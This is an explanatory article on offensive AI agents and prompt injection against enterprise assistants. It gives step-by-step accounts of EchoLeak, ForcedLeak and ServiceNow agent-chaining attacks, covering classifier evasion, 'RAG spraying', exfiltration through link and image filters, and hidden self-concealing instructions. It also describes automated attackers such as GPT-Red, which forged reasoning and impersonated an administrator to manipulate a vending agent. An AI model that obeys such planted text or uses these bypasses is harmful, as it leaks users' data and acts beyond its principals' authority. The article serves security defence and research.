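# Autonomous AI agents that attack chatbots and AI-powered enterprise tools

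## How AI-powered enterprise tools are built and what an offensive agent does

An AI-powered enterprise tool is a business application in which a language model responds to users and can draw on company data or other software. Examples include a bank's customer-service chatbot and an internal assistant that a consultancy's staff use to search old reports. An offensive agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning and carrying out steps to break into a target. Security firms use such agents to find weaknesses before criminals do, but criminals can use them too. To attack an enterprise tool, an offensive agent can mislead the model inside it or exploit ordinary flaws in the surrounding software.

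*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "large language model system" to mean the model together with its prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators.

### The path of one question

An employee in a purchasing department might ask the company's assistant which supplier contracts expire this quarter, and ask it to email the list to the department's manager. In the few seconds before the assistant replies, the request passes through a chain of components, and an intruder would gain something different at each one.

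The employee has to log in first. Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks what that person may see or do. A login server authenticates the employee once by verifying the password, then gives the browser a token, a string of characters that accompanies every later request as proof of identity. Authorisation has to happen each time somebody asks for a record. An intruder who steals the token doesn't need to exploit any other flaw, because the assistant will answer the intruder as it would answer the employee. It will also search the shared folders, so the intruder doesn't have to go through them by hand.

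The browser then sends the question to an endpoint, an address where the application accepts requests from other software. The chat window uses only a few endpoints. Others are for uploading files, listing earlier conversations or changing settings. Employees never see these addresses, but anyone who can reach the server can send requests to them. If a developer has forgotten the login check on one, an intruder can use it without an account.

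A subtler mistake is broken object-level authorisation, which older texts call insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Here the application returns a record without checking that the requester may see it. If an employee's conversation is number 5012 and the server will also return number 5013 on request, anyone can read every conversation in the company by trying other numbers. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two partner agencies, describes such flaws as common and hard to prevent once development is over, since each application needs its own checks and no standard library supplies them. It lists among the results a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. Broken access control, the broader category that includes this flaw, ranks first in *The Ten Most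 Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) from the software-security foundation OWASP, which collected data on more than 2.8 million applications.

Code on the server now assembles the text that the model will receive. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, such as to cite sources or never discuss salaries. Users normally do not see these instructions. An intruder who reads them learns which subjects the operator has tried to restrict and often which tools the model can use. Changing the system prompt, or the model settings and retrieval rules that make up the rest of the prompt layer, lets an intruder control how the assistant behaves towards everyone. Some products assemble the text on the user's own machine instead. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) warn against this in companies where users must not see each other's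 data, because a tampered copy of the program can skip the permission checks.

The model's training did not include the company's contracts, so the application has to find them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and places them in the model's input before it answers. It picks the passages that best match the question. Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, point out that a good match is no evidence of permission. In their notation, a safe search by user *u* with query *q* returns only those documents *d* for which

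relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is a threshold of relevance and P is the company's access policy. Search software left to itself applies only the condition on relevance. To see what follows, Arceo and Narsing filled a store with 300 synthetic documents from three invented departments and sent 300 questions in which a user from one department asked about another's material. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the questions brought back at least one forbidden passage. With a check before the search and a filter on its results, none did, at a cost of about 19 milliseconds. The documents overlapped in topic by design, so nobody should expect those percentages in a real company. Still, the leak required no skill whatever, only a question about something the asker was not supposed to read. A person who can add documents to the store gains something else, a way to put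 text in front of the model.

The system prompt, the passages and the question reach the model as a single text. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it works because models cannot reliably tell instructions from material they are only meant to read. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides it in content the model reads, such as a document. For example, a supplier could hide an injection in its own contract, which the model might then read when somebody asks about expiry dates.

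To email the list, the model makes a tool call, a request that other software do something, such as search a database or send an email. The model writes a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and feedback, then carries out the call and returns the result to the model. The model may call more tools this way until it produces an answer with no call in it. At this step, Arceo and Narsing are concerned about whose permissions apply. Agents commonly call tools with their own credentials, so if the assistant's account can read every mailbox, a person who steers the model can too. Even a tool that looks harmless can leak data. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) treats web search as one such channel, because a query that contains a confidential figure sends that figure outside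 the company.

The contract dates are stored in a database. The assistant's accounts, conversations, uploaded files and sometimes its system prompts are usually stored in one too. Applications send commands to these databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that the database wrongly executes as part of a command. This is possible when an application's code inserts the user's input directly into the command. For example, where the code expects a name, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL that is true of every row, and the database returns the whole table. CISA's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* (2024) recommends preventing this with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the command and the user's input separately and the database treats the input only as data. OWASP now describes SQL injection as low in frequency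 and high in impact. The impact can be very high for an assistant, because its stored conversations include things that staff would once have said in a meeting.

The application also logs each question, answer and tool call, so an intruder can look there for a second copy of the conversations. An intruder who can edit the logs can also hide the break-in. Many companies use a model hosted by an outside provider and send that provider documents to index. A stolen key to the provider's service gives an intruder access to whatever the company has stored there.

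### Two routes of attack

*MATRA* (2026) attributes the growing danger to the connections between the model's output and privileged tools, databases and retrieval. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) similarly recommends that defenders trace whole paths from an entry point to the attacker's goal, because the controls that might stop an attack tend to be at points the paths share, such as the login boundary or the tool connectors.

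An attacker can mislead the model without exploiting a programming error. The attacker writes text, gets it into the model's input and relies on the model to follow it, so the damage depends on what the model can read and which tools it can call. A chatbot without access to documents or tools can still be misled this way. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes a malicious website that lures users into copying a passage with hidden instructions and pasting it into the chat.

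Attacking the software around the model is the older method. The attacker sends requests to endpoints and looks for a missing login check, a record that the server should have withheld, or a command that the database should not have run. These attacks need not involve the model, so a filter for suspicious prompts is no defence when the attacker never sends one. Conventional software defences have limits too, since parameterised queries protect the database from injected commands but don't stop the model from following instructions hidden in a contract.

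Well-designed software can still limit what a misled model reveals. Arceo and Narsing sent their test system 90 questions that contained prompt injections. Without permission checks on retrieval, between 62% and 80% of the questions retrieved another department's passages. With the checks, none did, because the forbidden text never reached the model. The checks do not stop an injection from misusing documents the user is allowed to read.

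An attack by one route can also open another. If an assistant's system prompts are stored in a database with a SQL injection flaw that allows writing, an intruder can rewrite them to make the assistant give staff whatever advice the intruder wants, without changing its code. The security firm CodeWall reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that an attacker could have done this to McKinsey's chatbot Lilli, but it did not report rewriting anything itself. The reverse is possible when the model turns employees' questions into SQL, because an injected instruction may produce a harmful database command.

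### The agent's loop

An ordinary chatbot answers a question in one pass. An agent observes its target, plans, acts, reads the result and revises the plan, repeating this cycle until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the cycle into eight stages, from perception to reflection, but notes that simple agents skip some of them.

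*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) shows the loop in practice. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking, and told it to attack a test site without telling it what the flaw was. On one site, the agent moved between pages to choose a target and tried a default username and password. When those failed, it tried a standard SQL injection. It then read the source code, found that an input in the page's address went into a database query, and used that input to make the database append rows from a different table to its normal reply. On another task of the same kind, successful runs took 44 tool calls on average. Success depended heavily on the harness, falling from 73% of the flaws with full equipment to 13% when the researchers removed components.

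An agent needs memory to run a loop this long. The agent in *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) records which inputs it has tried, what the application seems to filter out and whether it is logged in, so that it doesn't repeat itself or lose its place. To find broken object-level authorisation, it compares the records the server returns to logged-in accounts for different identifiers. An agent can use the same cycle to mislead a model by sending a chat message instead of a web request, reading the refusal and trying another wording.

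Companies have long used vulnerability scanners, which automate part of this work without a language model. A scanner crawls an application, sends prepared inputs to each form and address it finds, and compares the responses with known patterns. It checks for familiar flaws quickly and thoroughly. Jaswal and Baghel observe that it cannot invent a new input when an application filters the prepared ones in an unusual way, and that it raises false alarms when harmless behaviour resembles a known pattern. *WebMaze* (2026) adds that scanners often fail to reach parts of an application that lie behind several steps, whereas a scanner built on a language model can find the login form, submit valid credentials and explore the pages beyond. Scanners also struggle to detect broken object-level authorisation, because the reply looks normal even though it went to the wrong user. CISA's advisory cautions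 that not every scanner can detect this flaw, and that those that can may need special configuration.

In practice, scanners and language models work together. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) uses language models to filter a scanner's findings, though it notes that language models on their own also produce many false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) recommends that browser automation handle the login and pass the list of pages to a scanner or to sqlmap, a SQL injection tool. An offensive agent may therefore spend much of its time running conventional tools, and its contribution is to choose which tool to run next and on what.

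An agent also differs from a chatbot that gives a person hacking advice. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), PentestGPT, a research system from 2023, could keep a coherent plan of attack, but a human had to type in every command and paste the output back. Shahriar and colleagues grade systems by how much they may do without approval, from level 0, which only recommends, to level 3, which plans and carries out the whole attack with little or no human involvement. These levels depend on a system's authority rather than its skill, so an adviser and a fully autonomous attacker can run on the same model. Removing the human eliminates the slowest part of the attack, but also removes someone who might have noticed that the target was the wrong one.

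### Penetration testing and red teaming

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *penetration testing*, most such tests involve looking for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. A red team exercise extends a penetration test to examine the organisation's ability to defend itself, according to the security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*. This brings in the people who should notice an intruder and respond.

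The term "red-teaming" has a looser meaning when applied to AI. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people often use the term misleadingly for all AI testing. This matters to buyers because a firm that offers to "red-team" an assistant may mean only that it will try a few thousand hostile prompts. An assistant can pass that test even if it has an unprotected endpoint outside the chat window.

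### A short history

Jonathan Cefalu of the startup Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name that September. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, and PentestGPT showed that a model could direct a break-in while a human typed the commands. In February 2024 Fang and colleagues reported a GPT-4 agent that needed no human to carry out its attacks. It exploited 11 of 15 flaws on sandboxed websites when given five attempts at each, and about 43% of its single attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. Developers then split the work among cooperating agents, and in 2025 began to train models by trial and error on hacking exercises in which a program can check success. The number of papers on such systems grew quickly, with 2 from 2023, 37 from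 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026, according to a count by He and colleagues. In 2025 researchers and security firms also began using offensive agents to attack AI products.

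## Why text hidden in documents can command an assistant, and what that has exposed

An attacker can mislead an assistant because of how language models process text. This weakness is the same whether a person or an AI agent writes the attack.

### One sequence of text

The text that reaches a model has three parts, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩,

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as documents, emails and the results of tool calls. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d as inert. The notation suggests three compartments, but the model has none. Software turns the whole input into one row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model calculates

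P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. It adds a token to the row and calculates again until the answer is complete. A sentence from a supplier's contract enters this calculation in the same way as a sentence from the system prompt.

Developers put markers in the row of tokens to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the operator and the user priority over anything else. This usually works, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency learned in training. Damianakis and Psounis cite research on models' internal workings, which found that injected text in a user's style registered as user text even inside the markers for a tool's output. The degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack succeeded.

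In direct injection, the attacker types misleading instructions into the chat, as when a customer tells a bank's chatbot to disregard the bank's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in a document that the assistant reads while answering someone else's question. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line asking for approval, and the assistant may obey it even though the candidate has no access to the system. Direct injection is useful to attackers only to the extent that the assistant can do things they cannot. Indirect injection can give them the rights of whoever asked the question, which may be extensive in a company.

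David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. The article is aimed at security professionals who assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, because in both an attacker supplies data that a system carries out as an instruction. The two attacks differ in how they can be fixed. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by setting the command before the user's input is added. If someone types SQL into a name field, the database searches for it as a name, however it is worded.

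A language model has no equivalent point at which its instructions are complete and everything that follows is data. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Even though SQL injection had a fix, it took a decade of leaks to establish better habits. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected them.

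Better markers would still leave another difficulty, because the data are supposed to influence the answer. A summary that ignored the contract would be useless. Much business writing also consists of requests. An email that asks the reader to send a signed copy to the legal department may describe what the user wants done, or it may be an attempt to obtain the document, and the wording can be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the assistant would have to know who wrote the email and what the user would think of the request.

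### How an injection uses the assistant's permissions

An injection can do its damage through a tool call that looks ordinary. Suppose the purchasing department's assistant reads a contract in which a supplier has hidden a request for its competitors' prices. The model writes a tool call to search the contract store. The harness checks that the call has the right form and that the assistant's account may search the store. Both checks pass, so the search runs. The store receives a request from a legitimate account, with no record that the supplier's hidden text prompted it.

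Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program, the deputy, to use authority that the outsider lacks. In conventional software, engineers can fix this by making the program check whose request it is serving. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably make that check on the text it reads. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input can use every tool connected to it, and judge the risk by the worst harm someone could do with those tools.

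To steal data this way, an attacker needs the assistant to read untrusted content, have access to private data and have some way of sending data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Sabotage doesn't require a way to send data out, because an injection that deletes records or changes a supplier's bank details does its harm inside the company. Companies usually know which documents an assistant can read, but they can easily overlook a way for data to leave, which may be just a picture in the assistant's reply.

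### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. To answer an employee, it searches the mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history that the employee can open. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can send them an email. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, used this to build EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack that needed no click from the victim. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they did it.

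The attack began with a plain-text email. Before incoming material reached the model, Microsoft screened it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia points out that classifiers need many realistic examples to learn from and that good collections are scarce.

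The email would then enter the model's input only if Copilot's search retrieved it. Such software typically converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email has one embedding and will match few questions, but a long email is split into pieces that each have their own. The researchers therefore wrote a long email whose sections opened as guides to things staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the hidden instructions in every section. Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying". In the researchers' test, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

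The researchers had considered a subtler method, adding random characters to a passage, which can greatly change its embedding while leaving it readable to the model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a passage and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, on a scale where identical passages score 1. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science scored higher than that. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they kept to the headings.

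The email Copilot retrieved contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's input, which could include the conversation so far and any file Copilot had fetched to answer the question. File permissions were still working at this point, because Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. Ravia compares the assistant to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's rights even when a less privileged user starts it. The email came from outside the company and should have had no control over internal data, but Copilot acted on it with an employee's rights.

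The researchers still needed a way to get the secret out, and Copilot could not send emails on its own. They had it write a link to a server they controlled, with the secret in the link's address. Anyone who followed the link would send them the secret, since a server records the addresses that browsers request from it. Microsoft had foreseen this and made Copilot remove external links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual notation for a link. It let through links written in a less common notation, which puts the address on a separate line.

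An employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which browsers fetch automatically. The less common notation got the image past the filter as well, but the browser blocked it. The content security policy on Copilot's page listed the domains from which the browser could load images, and the researchers' server was not on the list.

The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation first. A Teams service worked without that step. The browser requested the image from Teams, which requested it from the researchers' server using an address that contained the secret. The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons,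 so Copilot didn't list it among its sources. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it in the meantime. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter question-and-answer page, says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft's confirmation is some evidence, because it runs the service and its software handled each step, whereas victims would have had little to notice. Ravia credits the discovery to Aim's researchers and mentions no AI agent.

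EchoLeak's novelty is disputed. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection that caused concrete data theft in a working product, although the only people known to have taken data with it are the team that reported it. Willison had already seen similar thefts through links in a dozen products and regards EchoLeak as an extended variant. Removing the need for a click was an advance, because training staff not to click on strange links would not have stopped the attack.

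Aim's two accounts also differ on whether Copilot customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, while the shorter page says companies could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting, if it existed, would also have kept Copilot from using emails from a company's own customers and suppliers.

### The same pattern in other assistants

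Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and leads (people who might become customers). Its Agentforce product lets AI agents work with those records. Many companies also have a website form where anyone can submit an enquiry, which Salesforce stores as a new lead. The security firm Noma found that this form could serve the same purpose as the email in EchoLeak. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) reported its severity as 9.4.

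*ForcedLeak*, a report by Noma that Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum, describes an attack that researchers carried out by hand. They first asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered, which suggested that it would accept requests unrelated to sales. They then found that the form's name and email fields held only 40 or 80 characters, but its description field held 42,000, plenty for a set of instructions. When an employee asked the agent to look at the lead and reply to its questions, the agent also looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in an image's URL. Salesforce had a list of permitted image domains too, but one of them had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

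Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. By September 8, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had taken back the domain and begun blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma demonstrated the attack but reported no actual theft. The fix restricted where the agents could send data, but text from strangers still reached a model with access to customer records.

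In April 2026, another flaw involving the lead form was made public. Capsule Security's researchers had found related flaws in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building custom agents (CSO Online, 2026). According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), instructions in the form could make the Salesforce agent send lead data out by email. Restricting web addresses does little to stop an agent that can write emails. In the Microsoft product, the attacker's text arrived through a SharePoint form and could trigger actions that emailed customer data to the attacker. Both companies issued patches. The published accounts describe researchers' demonstrations and attribute no theft to criminals.

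In a test of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle IT requests, an injection passed from one AI agent to another. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni created an account that could file support tickets but not read other people's. In a ticket's description, Costello wrote instructions to copy in the contents of a confidential ticket, and to find another agent for the job if necessary. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, but ServiceNow had by default placed it in a team with a more powerful agent that could edit records. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, and the confidential text appeared in Costello's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed records out of the company.

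ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's tests. When AppOmni reported the behaviour, ServiceNow replied that it was intended and clarified its documentation. As ServiceNow says, customers can prevent the problem by changing their settings, but the risky settings were the defaults. AppOmni describes only its own tests and reports no attacks on customers.

In October 2025, Costello found a more serious ServiceNow flaw that required no injection. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow had given its AI agents a new connection to outside chat programs and protected it with the same password for every customer. Anyone who knew the password could claim to be any employee by supplying that employee's email address. This was an ordinary login flaw, and AppOmni judged that it would have done little harm in the older chatbot, where an impostor could have sent messages under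 an employee's name but not seen the replies.

The AI agents made the flaw dangerous because one of them, which ServiceNow shipped to all customers, could create records of any kind. Costello showed that an outsider could pose as an administrator and ask this agent to create a new account with full administrative rights. The outsider could not read the agent's answers but did not need to, because the agent did all the work in one request. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of the report and later removed the agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A filter for injections could not have helped, because ServiceNow's software had accepted the attacker as the administrator, whose instructions the agent was supposed to follow.

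Aim, Noma and AppOmni all sell protection for AI tools, so their claims to have found the first or most severe flaw of its kind should be treated with caution. The existence of the flaws is much better established, since Microsoft and Salesforce issued fixes and ServiceNow credited Costello. The researchers who found them spent weeks or months on a product and do not credit autonomous agents in their reports. However, much of the labour, such as trying one permitted domain after another, looks like work an agent could take over.

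### Can anyone eliminate injection?

Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. The way assistants are designed supports this view, and so do tests of existing defences. When researchers retested twelve defences against injections and similar attacks, most failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted to them, although the original tests of most defences had found almost no successful attacks. A filter that blocks known phrases can't cover the unlimited number of paraphrases. When Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the results of tool calls, early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted into the chat.

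Products have a similar record. A year after the EchoLeak repair, the security firm Varonis found another way to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts when an employee clicks a link. Text in the link's address becomes part of the prompt, and two conventional web flaws help to extract emails, meeting details and login codes. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and records that Microsoft has fixed it and that nobody exploited it. Each repair in this series dealt with a particular filter, domain or service, but none gave the model a reliable way to recognise an instruction from the wrong person.

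Still, laboratory tests exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they usually let the attacker know what the user has asked for, try many times and see each result. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that these conditions favour the attacker in their own experiments. Somebody who emails an injection to a company rarely learns how its assistant reacted, and risks being caught with every failure. A defence that fails in the laboratory may therefore stop a good share of real attempts. But emails cost almost nothing to send, so an injection that works at one company in a thousand may be worth sending to all of them.

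The evidence that injection will persist is strong for the assistants companies use today, but weaker as a forecast about all future models. David C presents permanent vulnerability as likely, and nobody has proved that a future model could not separate instructions from data internally. Even a model that did this would have to let documents affect its answers, so some room for manipulation would remain.

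Engineers can prevent some of the harms of injection, such as data theft, without preventing injection itself. They can assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and design the surrounding software so that little happens when it does. If the software blocks a particular kind of theft, the model cannot carry it out, whatever text it obeys.

### Designs that limit the damage

The oldest such principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Permission checks on retrieval are an example, but they would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the files that leaked. David C takes a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Copilot would have had no access while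 it was reading a stranger's email, because the stranger had none.

This rule would have prevented most of the thefts above, but it would also block a lot of useful work. An employee may want the assistant to consult a contract when answering a supplier's email, which requires combining a stranger's text with private documents. Reddy and Gujral note the same trade-off in Microsoft's reported response to EchoLeak, which included options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. An assistant with these restrictions may miss something relevant.

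Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is meant to give designers more choice. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The Salesforce agent had all three because it read a public form, searched customer records and could send email. Under the rule, Salesforce could have removed one of these abilities or required a person's approval. After the second flaw, it made human confirmation the default when an agent acts by email, according to the news site Claw Times.

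The rule is easy to apply, but it covers theft better than other harms. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things satisfies the rule if it has no access to private data, yet an injection could still make it publish false information on the company's website.

Human approval also has limits. AppOmni recommends it for any ServiceNow tool that can alter records or send email, and it would have given the administrator in Costello's test a chance to notice that a request to categorise a ticket had turned into an edit. But each approval takes up some of the time the assistant was meant to save, and people who confirm a hundred harmless actions a day are likely to stop reading the requests. Approval works only for actions the software recognises as actions. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed an image, so there was no tool call to approve.

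A more ambitious approach separates planning a task from reading untrusted data. David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on mitigating injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The other reads the untrusted documents and extracts what the program needs, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

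Suppose an employee wants a list of expiring contracts sent to the department's manager. Before any contract is opened, the planning model writes a program that searches the contracts, extracts the expiry dates, looks up the manager's address in the staff directory and sends the email. If a supplier has hidden an instruction to send the list elsewhere, it may well affect the reading model's output, but that model can only return a value for the expiry date. It cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient. The separation resembles a parameterised query, in which the software fixes the commands first and the data only fills the gaps.

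In the developers' own evaluation, CaMeL made the assistant moderately less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The loss is likely to be greater in jobs where the documents determine what to do next. If an employee asks the assistant to carry out whatever the manager's latest email requests, no model can write the program without reading the email. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules for each tool, and if the rules are too strict, the system will repeatedly ask the user for permission.

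CaMeL also leaves the content of an answer open to manipulation. The supplier in the example cannot redirect the email, but it may be able to make the reading model report a false expiry date, and the manager would receive a wrong list from a trusted assistant. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risks that remain after such measures, a language model may be the wrong tool.

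## Experiments with automated search for prompt injections

The researchers who found EchoLeak and ForcedLeak worked out the wording of their injections themselves. A language model can do this much faster. AutoPI, an attacking agent built by Damianakis and Psounis, tried about 100 injections a minute on two graphics processors. AI companies and academics use such agents to test models and to produce attacks for training the next version. Their experiments show how often current models follow planted instructions when an attacker can keep trying.

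### The search loop

Suppose an attacker can add text to a supplier's contract and wants a purchasing assistant to email the company's price list to an outside address. The attacking model receives this goal and writes a candidate injection. Software inserts the candidate into the contract and runs the assistant on an ordinary request, such as a question about expiry dates. A program checks whether the email went out. If it didn't, another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and diagnoses the failure. The assistant may have treated the text as part of the contract, or flagged it as an attack and warned the user. The attacking model reads the diagnosis and writes a new candidate.

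The search stops at the first success or when the attempt budget runs out. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal within that budget. Extra attempts can only raise this figure, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

Researchers call an attacker adaptive if it changes its method in response to how the target reacts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of its Gemini models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded in more scenarios when it saw the result of each attack before writing the next than when it wrote each attack independently. The advantage was largest when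 the model had many queries.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes an attacker that gets partial credit, because success or failure alone is a poor guide when almost every attempt fails. For each goal, the researchers list the tool calls that would achieve it and measure how far through the list the target gets. If the goal is to make an assistant send out a price list, for example, an injection that only makes it open the file scores higher than one it ignores. In the workplace-chat scenarios of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, this raised the success rate to 77.1%, from 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method.

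### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model with instructions to attack. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. The model tries many attacks and receives a reward for each one that succeeds, and training adjusts it to produce more attacks like those.

RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in 2025, is an early attacker of this type. According to Damianakis and Psounis, trained attackers reach very high success rates, but training often takes tens of thousands of queries. RL-Hammer also tends to settle on one pattern, because repeating an old trick earns the same reward as finding a new one. Rewarding variety is difficult because attackers can earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening, without changing the trick itself.

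OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models train against each other. In each round, software picks a task, a defender, a place for the injection and a harmful goal, such as sending a password to an outside server. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack works, and the defender receives one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task.

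As the defenders learned to resist one approach, GPT-Red had to find another. Early in training, it told the target to ignore its previous instructions. Later, it forged text that resembled the target's own reasoning, and the target treated the forgery as something it had already concluded. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker had settled on a narrow class of strategies, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a commercial GPT-5 model.

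OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the system with people who had attacked AI agents in a public competition. GPT-Red found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, compared with 13% for the humans. Part of that gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query it. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

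GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Its message included forged details that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. Few outsiders would have such an accurate simulation to practise on, but the test shows that an injection developed in simulation can work on the deployed product.

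### AutoPI's search

Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI in November 2026. It needs no training and uses an ordinary open-weight model, which anyone can download, to write its injections. The attacker cannot see the target's internal workings or system prompt and is not told which defences are in place, but it knows the user's request and its own goal. After each attempt, it learns whether the attack worked and sees the target's tool calls, their results and the visible replies. Damianakis and Psounis chose these generous conditions because they wanted to know whether any technique still works against models that resist the well-known ones.

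The search follows PIAtlas, a taxonomy by the same two researchers. PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

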